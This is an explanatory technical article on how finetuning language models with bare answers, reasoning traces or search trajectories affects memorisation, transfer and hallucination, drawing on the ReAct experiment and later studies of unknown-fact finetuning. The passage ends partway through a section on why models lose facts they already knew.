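# Finetuning language models on answers, reasoning traces or search trajectories: what is memorised and what transfers

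## What are the kinds of training example, and which words must come from the model's memory?

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large general corpus. This stage is called pretraining, and most of what the model can state about the world comes from it. Finetuning is further training on a far smaller set of examples, sometimes only a few thousand, which developers choose to make the model better at a particular job. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

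Developers can finetune a model for question answering on three kinds of example. The first pairs each question with its bare answer, the second adds written reasoning that leads up to the answer, and the third records a model searching an encyclopedia, reading the results and then answering. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued in *ReAct* that the first two kinds essentially teach a model to memorise facts, some of them possibly false, while the third teaches a more general skill of finding information. The argument for this starts from the wording of the examples and the formula that scores a model on them.

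Most of the work in this area uses supervised finetuning (SFT), which makes a model more likely to produce example texts written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training favours the ones that score well. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL, sums up the difference by saying that SFT teaches form and RL against a checkable reward teaches judgment. SFT can also teach facts, which this summary leaves out.

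### One question in four formats

The appendix to *ReAct* works through the question "Which magazine was started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women?" It comes from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues wrote full solutions by hand as examples for a model's prompt, then deleted parts of them to make the simpler formats. The table shows condensed forms of the four versions.

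| Format | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Answer-only | Arthur's Magazine. |
| Reasoning trace | Arthur's Magazine began in 1844 and First for Women in 1989. 1844 is earlier, so the answer is Arthur's Magazine. |
| Actions without thoughts | A search for Arthur's Magazine; the returned text, which gives the years 1844–1846; a search for First for Women; the returned text, which gives 1989; the final answer. |
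| Search trajectory | The same searches and returned texts, with a thought before each action: a plan to look up both magazines, then a note that the first began in 1844 and that the second comes next, then the comparison of the two dates. |

The model in this set-up has three commands. The first searches for a title and returns the first five sentences of that Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page does not exist. The second finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, much like a browser's find function. The third submits an answer. The text the tool returns is called an observation, and the model writes the rest of the trajectory.

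### The loss

SFT moves through a recorded text one token at a time. No search happens during this kind of training: the observations are already on the page, along with everything else. At each position the model takes in all the preceding text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POINTS-Seeker*, a recipe for training a model that searches with text and images, use a loss that, for a single example, comes to this sum:

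$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

T is the length of the example in tokens, x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t, and θ is the model's weights. p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to x<sub>t</sub> based on all the tokens before it. The loss mask, m, is 1 for tokens that the model is trained to produce and 0 for tokens that it only receives as input. Training averages the sum over a batch of examples.

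Suppose the model gives one target token a probability of 0.05 and another a probability of 0.95. The loss is about 3.0 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for the first token and about 0.05 for the second. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, note that the gradient on a target token's raw score (the number the model later converts into a probability) is the probability minus 1. That is −0.95 for the unlikely token and −0.05 for the likely one, so training pushes nineteen times as hard on the unlikely token's score.

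*InfoSFT* (2026) reaches the same point by rewriting SFT as RL. In this form, the reward for the example text is one divided by the probability the model gives it, and the reward for any other text is zero. An example that the model would itself have produced one time in twenty therefore has a reward of 20.

So, for each token, SFT pushes hardest on what the model does not already expect, such as a fact it does not know. A token can be improbable because it carries new information, or because it is wrong and the model had a better alternative. As Li and colleagues point out, SFT treats the two alike. Expected tokens may also have more effect in total. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common words and stock phrases are so frequent that their combined pull can outweigh that of the rare tokens that matter. In the invented figures, about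 sixty tokens at 0.05 nats add up to as much loss as one unknown date.

This pattern doesn't hold for every finetuning method. One variant, DFT, weights each token's loss by p, the probability the model already gives that token. The push is then p(1−p), which is 0.0475 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, so the unknown date gets no more push than the most predictable word in the sentence.

### Following the date through the text

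In the reasoning trace, the model has the question and the words "Arthur's Magazine began in", and must now produce 1844 (treated here as one token, for simplicity). The date doesn't appear earlier in the text, so it can only come from parametric knowledge, meaning facts that a model can state from its weights without looking anything up. If the model learned the date in pretraining, the loss on this token is low and the example teaches it little about the magazine. Otherwise the loss is high, and the direct way to lower it is to link the magazine to the year in the weights.

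The model has to recall a date from memory only the first time it appears in the trace. When 1844 is later compared with 1989, both numbers are already in the text and the model can copy them. The comparison itself is a procedure that would work for any two magazines. A single trace therefore requires the model to recall facts and also gives it practice at reasoning.

A trace can also contain an error that nobody notices. Suppose another model wrote the trace and put 1850 instead of 1844. The final answer is still right, so a filter that checks only the answer keeps the trace, and training teaches the model 1850 as strongly as it would have taught the correct date.

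In the answer-only version, the question names both magazines, so the model only has to choose between them. If it has no idea which is older, it might give each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. It can reduce that loss by storing something about the magazines or by learning to favour whichever name comes first, and the loss on this one example doesn't show which it has done. Other questions don't list candidate answers. One in the same appendix asks for the elevation range of an area on the edge of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, and no part of the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 ft, appears in the question.

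In the search trajectory, the opening thought rearranges the question into a plan, and the first action copies a title from that plan. The observation that follows contains the year 1844, so when the next thought gives 1844 as the year the magazine began, the model can copy it from a few words earlier instead of recalling it from memory.

| Token to predict | Where it can come from | Invented probability | Loss in nats |
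|---|---|---|---|
| "1844" in the reasoning trace | The weights only | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| The magazine's name, answer-only | The question supplies the words, the weights the choice | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "1844" in the thought after the search | The observation | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The magazine's name, after both dates | The dates in the text, plus a comparison | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The high probability in the third row assumes that pretrained models are already good at copying, and there is evidence that they have mechanisms for it. Attention heads are the components that let a language model use information from earlier positions in the text. *HeadMem* (2026) identified heads that match a question's words to the same words in a long context. In a Llama model, these heads directed 8.99% of a matched word's attention to the position right after the match, against 0.38% for other heads. In the example, the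 date comes right after "Arthur's Magazine" in the observation. Switching off the 64 heads most tuned to the question, out of 1,024, lowered the model's score on a long-context lookup test from 82.5 to 7.1, while switching off 64 random heads lowered it to a median of 48.2. The test had only 20 episodes. The heads also miss evidence that shares no word with the question, so they are presumably not the only route for copying.

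Even when a model could copy a date from the observation, it may already know the date and produce the same words from memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) separated the two sources by putting false statements in the prompt. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but the prompt placed it in the Americas, so the answer showed whether the model had copied or recalled it. The researchers used only questions that the models could answer correctly unaided. When the false statement addressed the question directly, three models of one to two billion parameters almost never gave the true answer. This is partly because the prompt told them to copy an answer if the context contained one. But when the researchers steered the models by adding a vector to their internal activations, inducing copying took a strength of 3, while restoring recall took 30.

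Trajectories also differ in how much of the needed information they supply. In the elevation example, a search for "High Plains" returns a notice that the name has two meanings, and the next action searches for "High Plains (United States)". The qualifier does not appear in the condensed notice, so it has to come from background knowledge. Other searches are unnecessary. *RACE* (2026), a method for generating questions about images, examined three open training sets for search agents. Only 22.3% to 61.8% of the trajectories both identified their target from the image and gathered evidence on each of several relevant entities. In the others, part of the question had a shortcut. A trajectory can allow a model to leave facts out of its weights, as the token-by-token argument shows, but a badly chosen question can waste that opportunity.

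### Why developers mask the observations

If m is instead set to 1 throughout, the loss also counts the observation, so the model has to predict the encyclopedia entry that follows the command to search for Arthur's Magazine. It has nothing to copy 1844 from, so the loss on the date is 3.0 nats again. The model also has to predict the place of publication, the magazine's genre and every other detail on the page from memory.

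According to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), observations make up over 85% of the content tokens in its search agents' trajectories. The masking in that title removes old results from what the agent reads, and is different from loss masking. Without a loss mask, most of the tokens counted in the loss would come from web pages, and a dataset meant to teach searching would in large part train the model to memorise those pages.

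Masking an observation leaves it in view for later tokens to draw on, but the model isn't trained to predict it. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to query databases, explains the reason most directly for RL, where training without a mask would reward memorising the contents of particular databases. *AgentMath* (2025) makes the same case for masking code interpreter output in SFT. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) masks search results and web pages in both SFT and RL because those tokens come from the tool rather than the agent. Masking can also exclude the model's own flawed turns, such as malformed commands, which *Traverse* (2026) does to keep the good parts of an imperfect trajectory.

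A model trained on unmasked observations may also write a search result itself when it should be waiting for the tool, and an invented result looks much like a real one. Software can prevent this by halting the model after each command. These arguments favour masking, but experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

In the original experiment, for example, Yao and colleagues describe finetuning their models to produce "all thoughts, actions, observations", and they mention no mask. Read literally, this means their search-trained models were also learning to reproduce Wikipedia text from memory.

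### Stored facts, invented facts and procedures

"Memorisation" has several meanings in this literature. Here it means learning that reproduces training items but does not help on new ones. Its opposite is transfer, an improvement on questions, tools or tasks that differ from those in training. A model that has stored the date 1844 for one magazine can use it wherever that date matters, but is no better at questions about other magazines. These terms cover three different effects of finetuning, and each needs its own test.

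Finetuning can store a fact in a model's parameters. The test for this is closed-book, which *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes as retrieving facts using only information stored in the parameters. An open-book test provides documents or a search tool. The survey cites an early comparison in which BERT-large, working closed-book, had the right answer among its ten best guesses 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a system that retrieved text. To show that finetuning stored the date of Arthur's Magazine, one would ask for it closed-book before and after training, in wording that differs from the training example. If the model could already give the date before training, finetuning did not store it. If it succeeds only with the wording of the training example, it has stored only a string of text, not the fact.

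Finetuning may also make a model more likely to hallucinate, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. The test for stored facts will miss this, because a model could learn every date in its training set perfectly and also acquire the habit of supplying a date whenever a question calls for one. Detecting that habit requires questions outside the training set whose answers the model does not know, perhaps about obscure magazines or ones that never existed. The measure is how often the model answers confidently and how often it declines, before and after finetuning.

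The last effect is learning a procedure, such as looking up two dates and comparing them. The natural test is to ask about magazines that appear nowhere in the training data. A sharper test is to change the observation so that it gives 1994 as the year Arthur's Magazine began. A model that follows the procedure should then answer First for Women. If it still answers Arthur's Magazine, the answer probably came from its weights. Replacing the encyclopedia with a different search tool would test whether the skill extends beyond one set of commands.

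A similar test works for reasoning without tools, using unfamiliar inputs instead of altered evidence. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a 13-billion-parameter model school arithmetic problems, then versions with longer numbers, decimals or base-2 notation. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. A model that had fully learned the procedure should not fall so far, but base-2 arithmetic is harder as well as rarer, so the drop cannot all be attributed to memorisation. On another task, capitalising book titles, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 53.1% when the instructions changed to an unusual rule.

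There is some evidence that facts and procedures are separable inside a model as well as in theory. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling recall circuits sharply reduced factual accuracy and left reasoning intact, while disabling reasoning circuits did the reverse. The study used only 30 questions of each kind, so the evidence for this separation still comes mainly from the behavioural tests.

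## What did the 2022 ReAct experiment find, and did it show memorisation?

The claim that finetuning on answers or reasoning traces mostly teaches memorisation comes from a single sentence in *ReAct*. Most of the paper is about prompting, where a model reads a few worked examples before each question and its weights don't change. Yao and colleagues also ran what they called initial finetuning experiments, found that results differed between the formats, and offered memorisation as the reason.

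### The experiment and its result

Yao and colleagues withheld the Wikipedia passages behind each HotpotQA question, so a model had to either remember the facts or look them up with the three commands. They deliberately made this search tool much weaker than the best retrieval systems of the time, to imitate a person browsing Wikipedia and force the model to reason about what to look for.

The experiment used Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (weights). The researchers prompted the largest model with six handwritten trajectories and kept only its successful attempts, as Yao and colleagues explain in a blog post. They finetuned the two smaller models on 3,000 of those attempts. The largest model answered 27.4% of test questions correctly in this format. If the training questions were about as hard, getting 3,000 successes would have taken roughly 11,000 attempts.

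With prompting alone, the search trajectory was the worst of the four formats for both small models, but after finetuning it was the best. At both sizes, finetuning on either search format (the full trajectory or actions without thoughts) beat finetuning on either closed-book format (bare answers or reasoning traces) by a margin that Yao and colleagues call significant.

The paper charts these scores without printing their values, but the text gives some bounds. The 8-billion-parameter model finetuned on search trajectories beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted in any of the four formats. The finetuned 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter model prompted in any of them, which puts it above 29.4% exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference answer after simple normalisation). That is still far below the 67.5% of the best specialised system, trained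 on about 140,000 examples.

Yao and colleagues attributed the gap to what finetuning taught the models, which was to memorise "potentially" hallucinated facts in the closed-book formats and to look things up, a "more generalizable skill", in the search formats.

### What happened with longer training

The most useful evidence for this explanation is in an appendix on training settings. All finetuning runs used batches of 64 examples, but the number of steps (weight updates, one per batch) differed by format. If every format had 3,000 examples, multiplying the steps by 64 and dividing by 3,000 gives the number of times each model went through its training set.

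| Format and model | Steps | Examples processed | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search formats, 8B and 62B | 4,000 | 256,000 | about 85 |
| Answers and reasoning traces, 8B | 2,000 | 128,000 | about 43 |
| Answers and reasoning traces, 62B | 1,000 | 64,000 | about 21 |

Yao and colleagues' reason is that the search formats generally benefit from more training steps and data, while the closed-book formats "degrade soon after finetuning".

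That is what one would expect if the closed-book models were memorising. A model quickly learns what an answer should look like. After that, the main way to lower the loss further on the same 3,000 questions is to store more about them, which doesn't help with new questions and may damage what the model already knew. A model trained on trajectories has more procedure to learn, such as how to choose a page title or recover from a failed search, and these skills also help with new questions.

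The main result, shown in the chart, compares models that could search during the test with models that could not, so the gap may partly reflect access to search. The appendix compares each closed-book model with itself earlier in training, when it had no search tool either, so lack of access cannot explain why a model gets worse.

The evidence is still thin. The appendix has no training curve, so we can't tell how far the scores fell or how soon. They could also have fallen because the models lost facts from pretraining or became worse at reasoning, without storing much from the new examples. Models tend to learn unfamiliar facts slowly, so even 21 passes don't guarantee that they learned the training facts. The obvious check would have been to ask the finetuned models their own training questions again, in different words. High scores on those questions, alongside falling scores on new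 ones, would count as memorisation in the sense used here.

Three thousand trajectories also contain far more text to fit than 3,000 answers, because a bare answer may be two or three tokens long, while a trajectory can run to hundreds, most of them copied from Wikipedia. The search models may have gone 85 passes without degrading partly because they had more left to learn, and they might have begun to degrade later.

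### What "potentially hallucinated" refers to

To see why the formats failed, Yao and colleagues read 200 of the prompted 540-billion-parameter model's outputs on HotpotQA. They sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each of the search-trajectory and reasoning-trace formats.

| What the readers found | Search trajectory | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Among correct answers** | | |
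| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Among incorrect answers** | | |
| Faulty reasoning, including repetitive loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Only the rows on correct answers bear on finetuning, because the training set excluded examples with incorrect answers. In those rows, 7 of 50 reasoning traces (14%) and 3 of 50 trajectories (6%) were flawed, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference among incorrect answers, 56% against none, is far too large to be chance. If the rates for correct answers held in training sets of 3,000 examples, about 420 reasoning traces or about 180 trajectories would be flawed.

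Some of these flaws are errors in reasoning rather than false facts. The sample trace for this category answers whether Vanderbilt University or Emory University came first. It correctly gives 1873 for Vanderbilt and 1836 for Emory, but concludes that Vanderbilt is older, and then submits Emory, which is the right answer. A model finetuned on this trace would learn a bad comparison and that the final answer need not follow from the reasoning.

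The sample trajectory in the same category is no better. The question asks which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and the search for About Time returned nothing. The model then wrote from memory that About Time is a 2013 film, and correctly concluded that San Marco came first. A filter that checks only the answer would therefore keep this trajectory. Training on trajectories can thus also teach a model to fill gaps from memory, particularly when they include a failed search.

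The phrase "potentially hallucinated" hardly applies to bare answers. An answer-only example contains one claim, which the filter has already compared with the reference, so it can be false only if the reference is wrong. This happens occasionally. Yao and colleagues found an outdated reference answer about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created. The worry about learning invented facts from the training text therefore concerns reasoning traces, and if answer-only finetuning causes hallucination, it must do so in some other way.

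### Where did the closed-book training texts come from?

The amount of false content in the reasoning traces depends on who or what wrote them, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes the training data as 3,000 trajectories with correct answers "generated by ReAct (also for other baselines)", and the words in brackets could mean two things.

The researchers may have repeated the procedure for each format. In that case, they would have prompted the 540-billion-parameter model to write reasoning traces without a tool and kept the ones with correct answers. Every fact in those traces would come from the large model's memory, and the 14% figure would be a fair estimate of how many were flawed. But each format would have had its own set of questions, because the large model doesn't succeed on the same questions with and without search. The reasoning-trace set would lean towards questions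 it could answer from memory, so a difference in the finetuned scores could come from the questions as well as the format.

Alternatively, the researchers may have taken the 3,000 search trajectories and deleted the actions and observations, as they did to make the reasoning-trace examples for their prompts. All formats would then share the same questions. The facts in the traces would mostly come from Wikipedia and would mostly be right, so "potentially hallucinated" would be a poor description of them. The harm would instead be that a small model was learning to state things that the large model had needed to look up. Some traces would also read oddly, because a common type of thought in the trajectories is that a paragraph doesn't contain the needed information, and that paragraph would have been deleted.

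Better fact-checking of the traces should help if the large model's memory supplied the facts, but it would change little if they came from Wikipedia, because they would already be accurate.

### Could access to Wikipedia explain the gap?

The finetuned search models might have done better because they could look up facts in Wikipedia during the test, regardless of what the other models had memorised. Even if finetuning on reasoning traces did no harm and taught a model to reason perfectly, the model would still fail any question whose facts it didn't know.

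A good reply is that access to the tool did not by itself raise scores on HotpotQA, where the prompted 540-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the tool than without it. The table below also shows this model's results on FEVER, a dataset in which the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

| Prompt format for PaLM-540B | Search tool? | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
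|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | No | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning trace | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning trace, majority answer of 21 attempts | No | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Search trajectory | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Search first, then memory if search fails | Yes | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Memory first, then search if attempts disagree | Yes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

The two-point gap between 27.4 and 29.4 is too small to show that search hurts. The project's code page, *ReAct Prompting*, lists 29.4 for the search trajectory on 500 random HotpotQA questions, which matches the reasoning trace's score in the table. With 500 questions, the standard error on a score near 30% is about two points. These results show no clear benefit from the tool on this dataset.

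Jovan Cvijanović of the University of Novi Sad repeated the prompting tests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo for a summer school application in 2025 and found the same pattern. On HotpotQA, the model scored 36.4 with reasoning alone and 29.4 with search trajectories. Without thoughts, it scored 28.8 when answering directly and 28.2 when searching. This is weak evidence, because it consists of two pages of results from one person.

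FEVER is an exception, where the search trajectory beat the reasoning trace by 4.6 points in the original tests and by 5.2 in the rerun. Yao and colleagues note that a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail, such as the year of a film, so looking up that detail matters more. Whether access alone helps evidently depends on the task.

The last two rows of the table combine the methods. In the first, the model searches for up to seven steps on HotpotQA (five on FEVER), then reasons from memory if it still has no answer. In the second, it reasons from memory several times and searches only if no answer gets at least half the votes. Both combinations beat either method alone, so search and memory must each have correctly answered some questions that the other got wrong. Scores with and without search therefore partly measure different abilities, which is another reason to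 be careful about comparing them directly.

So the reply is partly right. On HotpotQA, the small models did worst when prompted to search and best after finetuning on searches, with the same tool both times, so finetuning must have taught them something that made the tool useful. This supports the part of the explanation about search trajectories, but it doesn't show what the other models learned from answers and reasoning traces. Once a model knows how to use the tool, access to it could still account for much of the gap between the groups.

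### What did the search models learn?

The hand-checked errors suggest some fairly modest candidates for what finetuning taught the model. Nearly half of the failed trajectories contained faulty reasoning, and the model often repeated the same thought and action in a loop. Successful trajectories presumably contain few such loops, so a model finetuned on them would learn to avoid looping. It would also learn the syntax of the three commands and what to do when a title has no page. These are real skills, but they might be specific to this tool.

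Another possible explanation is the wording of answers. In the hand check, 28% of the incorrect reasoning traces had the right answer in the wrong form. For example, one answered "Psych" to a question about a television series, but the reference answer was a phrase describing the series. Since about 71% of all reasoning-trace answers were incorrect, roughly one question in five failed for this reason alone, and the estimate for search trajectories is similar. Finetuning on answers that match the references could recover some of this lost accuracy without teaching the model any facts or how to search. This would apply to all four formats, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it makes finetuned and prompted models harder to compare.

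The search models may also have learned facts, since their training apparently had no loss mask and so trained them to predict the retrieved text too. They made about 85 passes over the opening sentences of Wikipedia pages, which gave them more factual text to memorise than either closed-book format did. If test questions involved some of the same pages, part of the search models' advantage could have come from stored facts. Later work often trains models to predict less of the trajectory. For example, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) also uses search trajectories on HotpotQA, but trains the model to predict only the agent's next turn.

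A closed-book test of the search models would have shown how much they had stored. The reported finetuning test showed only a limited kind of transfer for the "more generalizable" skill, because the new questions came from the same dataset and the models had the same encyclopedia and commands. A test on another dataset, or with another search engine, would have shown more about how well the skill generalises.

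Researchers outside Google could not simply rerun the finetuning to settle these points, because PaLM was not openly available and the released code is for prompting GPT-3. *FireAct* (2023), which builds on the same format, said that follow-up studies on finetuning such agents were still sparse.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The models in the 2022 chart differ both in what they were trained on and in whether they could search during the test. Varying these separately would give four conditions, and the chart shows only two of them.

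| Training examples | No search tool in the test | Search tool in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | In the 2022 chart | Missing |
| Search trajectories | Missing | In the 2022 chart |

Write R for a model finetuned on reasoning traces and T for one finetuned on search trajectories, with "closed" and "open" for the test without and with the tool. The reported gap then splits into two parts:

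$$T_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{closed}} = (R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{closed}}) + (T_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{open}})$$

The first bracket is how much the trace-trained model, R, gains from access to the tool. The second is how much training on trajectories adds when both models have access. In a hypothetical case, R scores 20 without the tool and T scores 30 with it. If R scored 29 with the tool, access would explain nine of the ten points, but if R scored only 21, training would explain nine.

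Filling in that cell takes some care, because a model finetuned on reasoning traces has not been trained to issue search commands. One could include a few example searches in its prompt, or give both it and the model finetuned on search trajectories the relevant passages. The second method tests whether a model can use evidence, but not whether it can find it. Running both would show which of these abilities improves with finetuning on trajectories.

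The other missing cell, T without the tool, would test for stored facts. The prompt should ask for a direct answer, because with the search engine merely switched off, the model might keep reformulating the same query until it ran out of steps. If T did better than R here, trajectory training would have preserved or added more usable knowledge, perhaps through the Wikipedia text in the observations. Training a version of T with the observations masked would show whether that text was responsible.

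Even the full table could not establish memorisation without scores from the original model. If R without the tool scored 20 on new questions, and the same model before finetuning had scored 25 with the same kind of prompt, then training on traces would have made it worse at new questions. Memorisation would be the likely explanation if R also answered its own training questions almost perfectly when they were reworded. If R did badly on those too, the drop would have some other cause. A fair comparison of R and T would need the same training questions and the same underlying facts for both. Training would also need to stop when each model reached its best score on a separate set of questions, because 21 passes and 85 passes are very different amounts of training.

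## Does finetuning on answers alone store facts, and does it cause invented ones?

The models in the 2022 experiment got worse as they trained on bare answers, but nearly all of those answers were true, so false training text can't explain the decline. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested another explanation, that true answers do harm when the model doesn't already know them. The 2022 training data probably contained many such answers, because the small models were trained on a much larger model's correct attempts.

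Finetuning on answers alone might lead a model to state falsehoods in two ways. It might learn a false training answer as a fact, or it might learn to guess by training on true answers that it has no basis for. Checking the training data for errors would help with false training answers but not with guessing.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions by how often the answers were right.

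| Category | Definition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

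Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and trained a copy of the model on each for up to 50 passes. They tested each copy closed-book on other questions, so the training answers were no direct help. Because the models always gave an answer, a lower score meant more wrong answers, and they treat the score as a proxy for hallucination.

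### Does the model learn the unknown facts?

Finetuning on answers alone does store new facts, but slowly. Scores on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes through the training data. By then the model could reproduce most of the Known training answers (the top three categories together) but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce all the training answers. Because this check reused the training questions, it doesn't show on its own whether the model stored the facts or only the text. Learning the new facts also didn't help with other unknown facts. No finetuned model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

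Much of the benefit of finetuning comes from better access to facts the model already partly knew. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, finetuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown questions alone and then sorted all their questions again. About 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts had risen to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although none of them was in the training set, compared with only 3.4% of the Unknown facts. About 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had moved down. Some of this movement is noise, since sorting the same model twice gives slightly different results.

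The choice of training questions matters for the same reason. In the PaLM experiment, training on only MaybeKnown questions gave the best test score, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for only HighlyKnown ones. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably seems to help it retrieve other such facts.

### What learning them costs

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the test scores after every pass, across all their training sets:

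$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

K is the number of Known examples the model has fitted (can now answer correctly), divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in scores. If half the training set is Unknown, fitting that entire half should lower the score by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The actual score also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

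A formula like this can't show cause, because U rises with the length of training, and long training might do harm in other ways. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest for just as long. The decline nearly disappeared, so the Unknown examples were responsible. When training was stopped at the best point, scores with and without the Unknown examples were almost identical.

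Fitting Unknown examples also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes on Unknown examples alone, it answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. Accuracy also fell on seven relations that were absent from training. The effect there was smaller (a coefficient of −3.0), but the straight line fitted even better. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it worse at naming a company's founder.

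This may be what happened to the closed-book models that Yao and colleagues finetuned in 2022, which got worse soon after finetuning began. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Yao and colleagues didn't sort their questions by what the models knew.

The 2024 study used a single model, but later work has repeated the result on others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown ones. When the Unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points less accurate than when they were trained on known facts alone.

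The concentration of unknown facts in one type of question matters, as well as their overall share. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a model the biographies of 2,000 of them by further pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then finetuned it on questions about all four attributes, but for one attribute, such as field of study, they used only unknown people. The model's accuracy on that attribute was less than half that of a model finetuned only on known people, and its accuracy on the other attributes and on real Wikidata questions was also lower.

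Training on even a few unknown people did severe damage if the training set had no known people for the same attribute. Keeping some known examples of that attribute made the decline far more gradual. These runs lasted three passes, so short training does not guarantee safety when a whole category of fact is new to the model.

### What a model does when it doesn't know

A model can lower its loss on unfamiliar questions without learning a single answer, by making the same well-chosen guess for all of them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent "blind guess". The best such guess for a set of N examples is the probability distribution P that minimises

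$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(y_i)$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is the training answer to question i. The solution is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the set. Suppose the unfamiliar questions are multiple choice and their answers are half B and half C. Guessing evenly among four letters costs 1.39 nats per question, while guessing evenly between B and C costs 0.69. All the model needs to learn is which questions are unfamiliar and which answers tend to go with them.

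Kang and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and measured a question's familiarity by the probability the original model gave to the correct answer. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread. In another, they were evenly spread for familiar questions but always B or C for unfamiliar ones. Both finetuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set moved towards an even spread over the four letters, while those of the other model moved towards B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

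Another experiment used TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. A model finetuned on the true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, finetuned with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, gave that response more often instead. A third model saw equally many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it said "I don't know" about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones. So to teach a model to say "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar, the labels have to be on training questions it can't answer.

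Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four answer letters scored −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It declined to answer them when declining scored 0.

This is direct evidence that finetuning a model on correct answers to unfamiliar questions teaches it to guess. When every such question comes with a confident, specific answer, the model learns to answer other unfamiliar questions the same way.

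### Why facts the model knew go wrong too

Guessing explains errors on questions the model could never answer. It less obviously explains why models fail on facts they used to know, which is mostly what Gekhman and colleagues measured. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for those failures: a general habit of answering regardless of knowledge, limited capacity in the weights, and interference between similar facts.

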